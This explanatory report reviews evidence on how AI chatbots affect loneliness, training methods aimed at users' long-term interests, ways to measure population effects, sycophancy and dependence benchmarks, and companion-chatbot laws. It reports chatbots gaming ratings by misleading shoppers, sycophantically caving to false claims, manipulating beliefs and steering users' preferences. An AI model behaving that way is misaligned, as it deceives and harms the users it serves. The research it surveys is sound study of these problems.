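The best evidence that AI reduces contact between people comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely, met more people and spent more time socialising, partly because they asked others for help with tasks. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, so an assistant may reduce contact even if people don't treat it as a companion. The results cover only the participants, not the friends and colleagues they asked for help.

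Most young people with an AI companion also have a strong in-person friendship, so companions have not simply replaced friends. In Gallup's survey, as quoted by Slashdot, about 93% of young people had at least one such friendship and 33% had an AI companion. Even if everyone without a strong in-person friendship had a companion, 26% of young people would have both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. These figures don't show whether young people with companions see their friends less than they used to.

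Averages can also hide a growing gap between people. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a September 2026 paper in which researchers in Singapore argue that companions could deepen social inequality by giving well-connected people a place to practise and isolated people a substitute for company. If the first group became less lonely and the second lonelier, average loneliness might not change. Pang and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots. The chatbot seemed to intensify whatever emotional state the person was already in. But they recruited from a single Chinese-language community, and so few interviews cannot show how common either outcome is in a population.

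Social norms are even harder to study. If people get used to a listener who is always available and needs nothing in return, they may start to expect more of their friends, or offer them less. The lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks of sycophantic AI use could be an early sign of this. But researchers would have to ask users and non-users the same questions over many years to establish a change in norms, and none of the studies described here has done so.

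An average does not show how diverse people's opinions are. If ten people each ask a different friend whether to resign, they will hear a range of opinions. If they all ask the same chatbot, and it leans slightly towards resigning, it will push them all in that direction. Sycophancy could have the opposite effect, because a chatbot that confirms what each user already thinks leaves their views as far apart as before or drives them further apart. Either effect could be large without changing the average opinion.

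## Training for users' longer-term interests

Providers mostly infer what users want from what users do. This goes wrong when people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl, takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. That is fine if the bowl held salad, but if it held crisps, the guest may be hoping that someone moves it out of reach.

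Their model was meant for social media but also fits a chatbot. It splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's judgment as what she really wants. Each reply is worth v to her while the conversation is still useful, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each reply, the conversation stays useful with probability q. Once it stops being useful she would like to leave, but after each reply impulse keeps her there with probability p. On average:

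replies read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the useful part of the conversation, and the second covers the part that impulse adds. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Conversation | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Hard to leave (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to leave (q = 0.9, p = 10/11) | 20 | 0 |
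| Useful for longer (q = 13/14, p = 0) | 14 | 14 |

If p rises above 10/11, conversations leave her worse off overall, and she stops using the chatbot. A provider that adjusts p to maximise use will therefore settle at the point where she gains nothing. The provider could not detect this from conversation length, because the second and fourth rows look identical in its data.

Replies that are hard to resist can also be good for her. If their value rises with p as 2 + 0.4p, her benefit peaks at 11 when p = 0.5. The provider in this model wants to benefit its users, but fails because it sees only how long they stay.

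### When the chatbot changes what people want

In this model, the considered self knows what she wants, and using the product doesn't change that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up satisfied in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

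Ordinary training assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can score differently under different values of θ. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and gives the first one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. After n conspiracy theories the total is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him.

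Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| The user's at the end | It ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more freely |
| The user's at the start | It can lock in early views, or pursue an old ambition that now makes the user miserable |
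| The one the user would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user's about the next step only | Clickbait works immediately |
| One that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible one, each of which must prefer the result to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

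Training on human preferences most resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after it has already had a chance to influence them.

Optimising over a longer period can reveal costs that arrive late, such as the trust lost through clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also gives a system time to influence users in slower ways and be rewarded for doing so, so it is not a reliable solution. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work everywhere, but they are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

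The problem is probably worst in close relationships, because falling in love with a character affects how a user judges it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers should evaluate a system within the relationship it forms with a user, where preferences and perceptions shift. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to raise a short-term reward, such as ratings or conversation length, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no attacker to guard against.

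They leave three questions open: how to weigh a user's present wishes against her future interests, how she can make her own choices while the relationship shapes them, and how to value AI companionship alongside human company. Anyone who proposes a replacement for approval has to answer all three, at least implicitly.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

One proposal is to ask people to rate advice only after they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposes people to bad advice, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens, and a judge then rates the advice. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised, so raising false hopes does not improve its rating.

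In the main experiment, small Llama models acted as chatbots, advising shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked something the shopper needed. Otherwise it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. A larger model played the shoppers during training. When the models were trained on ordinary immediate feedback, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

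The team then tested two of the trained models on 200 real people, half with each model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

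An A/B test that used the first row would have found almost no difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that didn't.

Personal advice is harder to assess, because a simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution but has to guess how the woman's life would go after she resigned. If it overestimates how easily people find work, the chatbot will learn to encourage resignations. Hindsight could also favour excessive caution, because someone who stays in a bad job seldom finds out what she missed. Similarly, people in the human study who bought nothing received no new information.

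### Surveys weeks later

Providers can also follow up with real users instead of simulating them. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. The provider would ask consenting users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. It would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only where the measures proved valid. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) similarly proposes turning such data into rewards or constraints.

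"Long-term" can also refer to keeping a conversation going, which is quite different from serving the user's longer-term interests. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) also criticises training for immediate rewards, but its remedy is to sustain the dialogue, and one of its reward signals is the predicted probability that the user will end the chat.

A survey answer reflects hundreds of replies and everything else that happened that month, so it is difficult to tell which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a value model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. In the simplest version,

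reward for a reply = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

If a question about savings raises the predicted chance that the woman will be glad of her decision from 50% to 60%, the question earns a reward of 0.1. The rewards in a conversation add up to the total change in the prediction, so prolonging the conversation earns nothing by itself. But the value model is another proxy, and a chatbot can learn to raise the model's predictions without helping the user.

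Surveys are probably better for choosing between finished versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wellbeing of 0.03 standard deviations, a provider would need about 17,400 answers per version, which is a small number for ChatGPT. But people who have quit seldom answer, so a version that drives away its unhappiest users may look better. Surveys also rely on the user's judgement at the end, as in the second row of the table by Carroll and colleagues, so a chatbot that persuades the woman that losing her flat was liberating would score well.

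What users are asked matters, as well as when they are asked. Participants in the British trial found warm chatbots more engaging but not more helpful, and Kirk and colleagues report that the helpfulness ratings stayed stable all month. So a provider could remove some of the bias towards warmth by asking users whether the chatbot had helped.

### Written standards and penalties for sycophancy

Scoring replies against a written standard requires no data from users, only the standard and a judge, which can be another model. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) contains such a rubric. A reply earns 3 points for referring to any principle of flourishing in the relevant area of life, but only 0.5 for giving references for its facts. A model trained on this rubric could score well by naming principles without citing evidence. The rubric also covers love, "responsible stewardship"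 and, where relevant, spiritual wellbeing, which some users would welcome and others would find intrusive.

Anderson and colleagues suggest narrower standards, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider another person's perspective and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. They acknowledge that researchers would first have to show that these features predict better outcomes. Even then, a model could learn to meet the standards superficially, for example by adding "How might your manager see this?" to the end of every reply.

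Penalising sycophancy has the more modest aim of removing a known fault. It requires examples in which the developer knows that the user is wrong or has offered no evidence, and it can teach a model to be stubborn instead of honest. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small models gave up a correct answer under pressure alone, and how often they corrected a wrong one when shown evidence. After training to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself about 50 points less often.

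Training on both skills together worked much better in that case. But across four models and four datasets, it failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations. The two skills rely on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why they are hard to separate. This kind of firmness would harm a user who corrects a chatbot with a good argument.

Other methods have different limitations. Shapira and colleagues propose choosing the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, provided it agrees with users no more than the starting model did. This stops preference training from adding sycophancy, but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a reward that reduces sycophancy, apparently because it scores rarer answers higher. That helps when most candidate answers flatter the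 user, but it might also reward an answer for being odd.

### Training on wellbeing itself

The most direct approach is to reward improvements in how the user is doing. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*. Their simulator tracks each user's emotional state and thinking about the problem. If a reply improves both or worsens both, it earns

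reward = w × emotional change + (1 − w) × cognitive change

The weight w is high when the user is very agitated or very flat, on the theory that such users need comfort before advice. If one state improves and the other worsens, both count equally. Bo and colleagues say this prevents a gain in one from making up for harm in the other, but it only limits the problem, because a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.2 still earn a reward of 0.2.

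The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with the same model before this training and with a rival method that rewards only emotional improvement.

| Model | Emotional score | Cognitive score | Overall quality of replies (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.1 | 56.7 | 2.28 |
| Emotional reward only | 74.0 | 59.8 | 2.70 |
| Both rewards | 88.9 | 69.3 | 2.74 |

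The simulated users were much better off with the new method than with its rival, but the replies were hardly better, so the model may partly have learned what this simulator responds to. People judged how reasonable the simulator's outputs were, and the ranking of existing methods stayed much the same when another language model ran the simulator, but neither check shows that real users would benefit. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns and the reward covered at most the next three, so the method trains for how someone feels a few minutes later.

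Anderson and colleagues recommend established questionnaires for real people, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, mainly for evaluation. If a provider trained a chatbot on the answers, the chatbot could raise the scores by lowering people's expectations. If the provider inferred wellbeing from conversations instead, it would have to monitor people's moods, and the chatbot could improve its score by discouraging complaints.

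### The objection from autonomy

Suppose a widower of 70 talks every evening to a companion chatbot that plays his girlfriend. He knows it is a program, he enjoys it, and he doesn't want to date again. He might score lower on a wellbeing measure because he eats alone, and a chatbot trained on that measure might start steering him towards a bridge club instead of providing the romance he asked for.

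Nobody has shown that he is making a mistake. The British trial found no average harm from a month of using a warm AI, and the French trial is weak evidence about people who choose a companion for themselves. Even if he were mistaken, adults make riskier decisions about marriage, alcohol and money, and most people think adults should be free to make them.

A provider is also badly placed to judge users' longer-term interests. To optimise wellbeing, it must decide how to weigh an evening's pleasure against a possible friendship, or contentment against ambition. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle, and Anderson and colleagues deliberately avoid committing themselves to one doctrine. A provider training a model can't avoid it, because the reward has to be a number. ChatGPT would then apply one company's answer to over a billion people, most of whom would never know it was doing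 so, whereas a disapproving friend is one voice among several.

Anderson and colleagues compare a good chatbot to a parent who refuses sweets, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticises bad ideas. The comparison with parents doesn't work for adults, because a company has no parental authority over them. The other two comparisons are better, but people choose their therapists and mentors, know roughly what they are for, and can leave.

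The objection, which the GPT-4o protesters also raised, counts against current practice too. It is a reason to keep the warmth the widower asked for, but not extra warmth that a provider selected because it brought people back.

### Letting users choose the goal

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing. It answers the charge of paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from guidance towards goals that others impose on them. Users who just want their instructions followed could have that too.

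Anderson and colleagues propose an assistant that lets users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it or switch modes at any time.

This meets most of the objection, since the widower can leave the coach off. But it doesn't solve the problem of Alice, who chose a strict assistant and then wanted fast food. If she can turn off the strictness at once, she loses it just when she had wanted it to apply, but if the provider stops her, it is enforcing her old wishes against her present ones. Having the change take effect the next morning might be a reasonable compromise for food, though not for someone who urgently needs a different kind of help.

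The people who would benefit most may also never choose the coach, just as most people in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues passed over the challenging chatbot. Most users will presumably keep the default, so somebody has to decide what it is optimised for. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit them.

### Limiting only manipulation

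A narrower response is to leave users' goals alone and restrict the tactics an AI may use. The widower could keep his AI girlfriend, but it could not beg him to stay when he says goodnight. This approach doesn't require a theory of the good life, and it is consistent with the evidence that such tactics keep people talking longer without their enjoying the extra time.

It is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. Begging is easy to recognise, but a hint that the character has one more thing to say is harder to judge because people say such things to each other innocently. Moderate warmth can also increase attachment without any trick. A rule based on intent would miss habits that a model picked up in training without anyone planning them, while a rule based on effects could forbid ordinary charm.

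A better test might be whether users would accept the influence if they knew about it. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. A provider could tell a sample of users that its characters hint at unfinished business when people try to leave, and that this keeps them talking longer, then ask whether they want it. Some would say yes, and they could keep it. The test is imperfect because attached users may approve of almost anything, but it concerns a specific tactic and doesn't require the provider to define wellbeing.

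### Stricter rules for minors

The objection from autonomy is much weaker for children. Few people think that a 13-year-old has a right to a romantic chatbot, and the comparison with a parent who refuses sweets fits children better than adults. A provider could therefore give adults wide freedom but set firm limits for minors on romance, flattery and appeals to keep chatting.

To apply such limits, the provider has to find out which users are minors, which may mean collecting more information about everyone. It would also have less evidence about what to train for with children, since the main trials of warmth and sycophancy enrolled adults. Limits on particular behaviours are therefore easier to justify for children than training towards a wellbeing score.

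Age is only a rough guide to vulnerability. A cautious 17-year-old may need less protection than a 40-year-old whose marriage has just ended and who talks to an AI companion until four in the morning. Treating the older man like a child would be insulting, but he has as much reason as any child to want a chatbot that doesn't pressure him to stay when he tries to end the conversation.

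## How population-level effects can be measured

If a companion provider stopped its characters from pressuring people to stay, it could confirm within days that conversations had become shorter. Finding out whether its users were less lonely a year later would be much harder, because loneliness changes slowly and for many reasons. Some of the people affected may also never have opened the app. Researchers have six main methods, and each misses something that another can detect.

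| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost | Main ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Bad replies, before release | Effects on people | Computing and checking the scores | False reassurance |
| Short A/B test | Changes in use, ratings and replies | Slow or rare effects | Little, for a provider | Users rarely know they are taking part |
| Long-run group on an older version | Effects that build up over months | Effects on non-users | Running two versions for a year | Withheld safeguards |
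| Staggered release | Effects on whole communities | Effects slower than the delay | Later launches | The first places bear the risk |
| Panel linking surveys to usage logs | Which kinds of use go with which changes | What caused the changes | Keeping people in the study | Privacy |
| Monitoring after release | Rare, severe harm | Harm that nobody recognises | Permanent staff | Privacy and false alarms |

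### Choosing the outcome

A study's result can depend on which outcome it measures. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, chatbot use predicted loneliness as measured by a single question, but not scores on a broader measure of social connection.

Researchers have to rely on users to report their own loneliness, and a chatbot may change what users count as company. Measures of time spent with other people are less affected because users can count dinners and phone calls. But more time with others isn't better for everyone, and a researcher who counts a contented widower's evenings alone as harm has already taken a side in the debate about autonomy.

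*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) offers questionnaire items on dependence, such as "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI." People may not know they are dependent until they lose access to the chatbot, so it might be better to ask volunteers to go without it for a week and record how they cope.

Judgement is the hardest to measure. Anderson and colleagues suggest adding outcomes specific to the decision. For the woman with the job, researchers could ask six months later whether she regrets her choice and whether she can pay her rent. The second question matters because a persuasive chatbot could convince her not to regret her choice.

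Researchers should name their main outcome before they see the data. If they test 20 unaffected outcomes at the 5% significance level, on average one will look significant by chance. For studies of companions, the best main outcomes are probably time spent with other people and dependence on the chatbot, since neither improves merely because users enjoy the chatbot more.

### How many people a study needs

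For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a difference of d if it exists. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 392 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 39,200.

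A university team can recruit 392 people per group, but only a provider can easily reach 39,200. Even the French trial, with more than 12,000 participants, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more. If one person in twenty answers a survey, a provider has to invite 784,000 people per group to get 39,200 responses. Two groups of that size make up about 0.13% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises if the unhappiest people in one group stop answering.

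A difference of 0.02 standard deviations would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 51st. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of users are severely lonely, shifting the whole curve up by this much would raise that share to about 5.2%, or about 2.5 million more people among 1.2 billion users.

The same average could also come from a larger effect on fewer people. If a new version makes one user in ten lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others, average loneliness rises by 0.02. A study of all users needs 39,200 people per group to detect this, while a study of only the vulnerable tenth needs 392. Researchers would have to identify these people before assigning versions, for example with a survey, because the new version might change who seems vulnerable.

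An average can hide harm. If 95% of users become less lonely by 0.03 standard deviations and the other 5% become lonelier by 0.57, the average stays the same. Researchers should therefore also compare how many people in each group are severely lonely. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found a similar concentration in companion transcripts with signs of emotional over-reliance, where all 16 claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs came from five transcripts (6.9% of the total).

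### Keeping some users on the old version

A short A/B test can mislead about lasting effects because first impressions fade, as they did for the warm chatbots in the British trial.

A provider can extend the test by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the older version for a year. It would survey both groups every few months, including people who had stopped using the chatbot.

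A holdout compares one version with another, so it can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time, as people in the older group try rival products or open second accounts. And the provider has to keep the older model running and secure, which takes hardware and engineers away from newer ones.

The most serious problem is ethical, because if the new version handles a crisis better, the provider is withholding that improvement from the holdout group. OpenAI's estimates imply that in a holdout of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 18,000 people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent and get replies from the older model.

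The provider could reduce this risk by giving safety fixes to both groups and holding back only the change in personality. It could also make the holdout much smaller, since 100,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 if 40% answered the survey. About 150 of them a week would still show those signs, which is a good reason to set rules in advance for ending the study early.

Providers rarely ask users for specific consent to A/B tests, but a year-long study of loneliness needs it more than a test of button colours does. Asking for volunteers makes the sample less typical of all users, but the comparison stays fair if the provider assigns volunteers to versions at random after they agree.

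### Effects on people who don't use the chatbot

Random assignment of individuals fails when one person's chatbot affects someone else. Statisticians call this interference, and the usual comparison assumes there is none.

A randomised trial can underestimate the effect of a full release when people who get the new version affect those who don't. In a simple example, pairs of friends meet every week, and a new version of an AI assistant leads each person who gets it to cancel one hour with the other. If everyone gets it, each person loses two hours of company. If a trial gives it to a random half of people, those who get it lose 1.5 hours on average, because they cancel one hour themselves and half of their friends cancel another. Those who don't get it still lose half an hour on average. The trial therefore finds a difference of one hour, half the effect of a full release.

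Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising whole towns or schools and surveying everyone there, including non-users. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each extra answer adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and ρ at 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting a difference of 0.02 then takes roughly 431,000 people in 431 towns per group. A provider also has no ready way to contact people who don't use its product, and unlike a social network, it usually doesn't know who its users' friends are.

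A staggered release is a cheaper version of this design. The provider launches in some places earlier than others, ideally in random order, and researchers compare how outcomes change in each place, using the difference-in-differences method that Yuan and colleagues applied to Replika users. Economists have used the same method to study Facebook, which reached American colleges at different times from 2004, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health.

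The comparison ends when the last place gets the product, so a three-month delay can't reveal an effect that takes two years to appear. Local events can also distort the results if the provider launches in only a few places. For general assistants, the chance to compare places with and without them has mostly passed, but the method could still work for a new memory feature or companion mode. The method can't detect a change in norms that spreads through a whole country at once, because no unaffected place is left for comparison.

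### Following people through surveys and logs

Surveys reveal how people feel but record their chatbot use poorly, while logs record use well but reveal little about feelings. A panel study that links the two could establish, for example, whether people see less of their friends after they start using a companion late at night.

Knowing which change came first helps show causation but doesn't settle it, since something else, such as a break-up, could lead to both. One provider's logs also miss what people do on other apps. Panels lose participants, as the year-long Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues did. A provider could partly solve this by continuing to follow the logs of people who stop answering, if they had agreed to that.

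Linking the data makes privacy harder to protect because it connects a record of someone's loneliness to a record of their most personal conversations. In its study with MIT, OpenAI used automated classifiers that returned only labels and kept no conversation text. That is a sensible precaution, but a label such as "seeks emotional support" is still sensitive when attached to an account.

### Monitoring for rare harm

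Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects too rare to appear in trials. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Britain therefore set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected reactions to medicines already on sale.

A similar scheme for chatbots could collect reports from users, families and clinicians. Analysts would look for types of harm that are unusually common in reports about one version. For example, if 30 of 1,000 reports about a new version concern delusions, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other versions, the share is three times as high. This would justify an investigation but would not prove that the new version causes delusions, because a newspaper story about delusions could produce the same difference. Doctors may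 also never ask whether a patient uses a chatbot, whereas they usually know which medicines the patient takes.

Providers can search for cases themselves with classifiers, but rarity makes these unreliable. Suppose that 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates. A classifier detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users:

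| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No such signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |

About 39% of the flagged users (630 of 1,629) are true cases. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 41%, but a specificity of 99.99% would raise it to 86%.

These errors also distort trends. If a new version doubled the number of true cases, the number of flagged users would rise by only 39%. If the number of true cases stayed the same but a change in how people write doubled the false alarms, the number of flagged users would rise by 61%. A provider should therefore have clinicians check a random sample of flagged conversations from each version before drawing conclusions.

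Checking requires people to read some very private conversations, ideally with names removed. The provider must also decide what to do about the users it flags. Offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending police to their home could do a lot.

### What current benchmarks find

All the methods above expose real people to a chatbot before anyone knows its effects. Benchmarks avoid this by having one model play the user and another judge the replies.

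Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold a correct position when a user keeps insisting on a wrong one. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had endorsed the false claim or stereotype after 5 and 25 exchanges. The figures for false claims include a few cases in which the model's first answer was already wrong.

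| Model | False claims, 5 | False claims, 25 | Stereotypes, 5 | Stereotypes, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

A test that stopped after five exchanges would have found no problem with GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. When models gave in, the reasoning that Tang and colleagues could read often still contained the correct position.

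Few people argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds, so *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is useful for its five-exchange conversations about more ordinary matters, such as a complaint against a colleague. Eight current models were sycophantic in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of these conversations, and the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 27%. These rates probably overstate how often the models are sycophantic even in conversations of this kind, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

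They also scored whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy from 64% to 7% but raised its rate of failing to respond properly to feelings from 5.5% to 42%. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have shown only the improvement. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 25% without making the model colder, though the team had tuned that prompt to its own scoring rules.

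The broadest results on dependence come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. In the tests of emotional dependence, the models showed desired behaviour, such as encouraging healthy coping, 62.8% of the time, but avoided undesirable behaviour only 35.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at avoiding undesirable behaviour, at 59.7%. Models almost always invited the user to continue, although the test is strict and may count ordinary offers of help as invitations.

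In one ImpactBench conversation, similar to the job example, a simulated user was choosing between a secure job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped compare the two, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It withdrew the advice when the user challenged it, so a judge who read only the last reply would have missed the problem.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with a simulated user trained on real people's messages. The simulated user reveals more about itself only if the chatbot has responded well, and withdraws if the chatbot lectures or rushes it. Of the 28 chatbots tested, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom. Like the others, they most often failed by sounding warm without giving much real support.

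### Whether the scores predict effects on people

A benchmark score can predict users' well-being only if the judge correctly identifies the AI's behaviour, the simulated users act like real ones, and the AI's behaviour affects people.

Automated judges agree fairly well with human reviewers. In ImpactBench, the automated judge agreed with most of the human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories affect chatbots, the judge and human annotators agreed on whether a reply was unacceptably sycophantic in 78% of 50 samples. Part of the disagreement arises because experts also disagree about these judgements. On four ImpactBench measures that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed only 44–73% of the time.

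Simulated users are a bigger weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user could change a chatbot's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Both studies used practical tasks such as customer service, and emotional conversations may well be harder to simulate.

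*PRISM-X* used GPT-4o to imitate each of its 530 participants. The simulation reproduced their overall ranking of four models but predicted individual judgements poorly. Simulation may therefore be adequate for choosing the version that most people prefer, but not for finding the minority that version harms.

Benchmarks also can't establish how common a problem is, because researchers design the test conversations to provoke failures. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, well below the 26–64% that models scored in *FIGS* without special instructions, though the two used different definitions. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

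The product may also behave differently from the model tested. ImpactBench tested models without the prompts, memory and safeguards of the finished apps. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved some of Claude Mythos 5.1's safety results.

The link from behaviour to outcomes has the least evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In most conditions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, finance or health, sometimes with explicit instructions to manipulate them. In the other conditions, participants read information cards. The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the conversations and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or committed money.

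The model could change both, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Results also differed between countries and subjects. A benchmark that counts such tactics may therefore misrank how dangerous models are. The experiment couldn't test severe harm because causing it would be unethical. It also tested only persuasion, and dependence may work differently.

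None of these benchmarks has yet been compared with users' loneliness or dependence months later. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test of support for users' autonomy does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), some developers of safety benchmarks doubted the benchmarks' value, and one said that companies often publicise them "as a part of PR campaign".

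A provider could test the link by scoring each version on a benchmark and comparing the scores with results from its long-run groups. With ten versions, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could take years of ordinary releases. Randomly assigning users to several versions at once, as Kirk and colleagues did with five levels of warmth, would be faster. The provider could then check whether users of the better-scoring versions see more of their friends.

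## Laws on what chatbots may be designed to do

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York has since added a second, much stricter law, and the European Commission has proposed two laws that would limit how chatbots hold people's attention. The rules fall into four groups.

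| What the rule reaches | Example | What a regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling users that they are talking to AI | The notice was missing |
| Output | No replies that encourage self-harm | The chatbot wrote such a reply |
| Feature | No use of what a child confided yesterday | The product had the feature |
| Purpose | No praise meant to keep a child talking | Why the praise was there |

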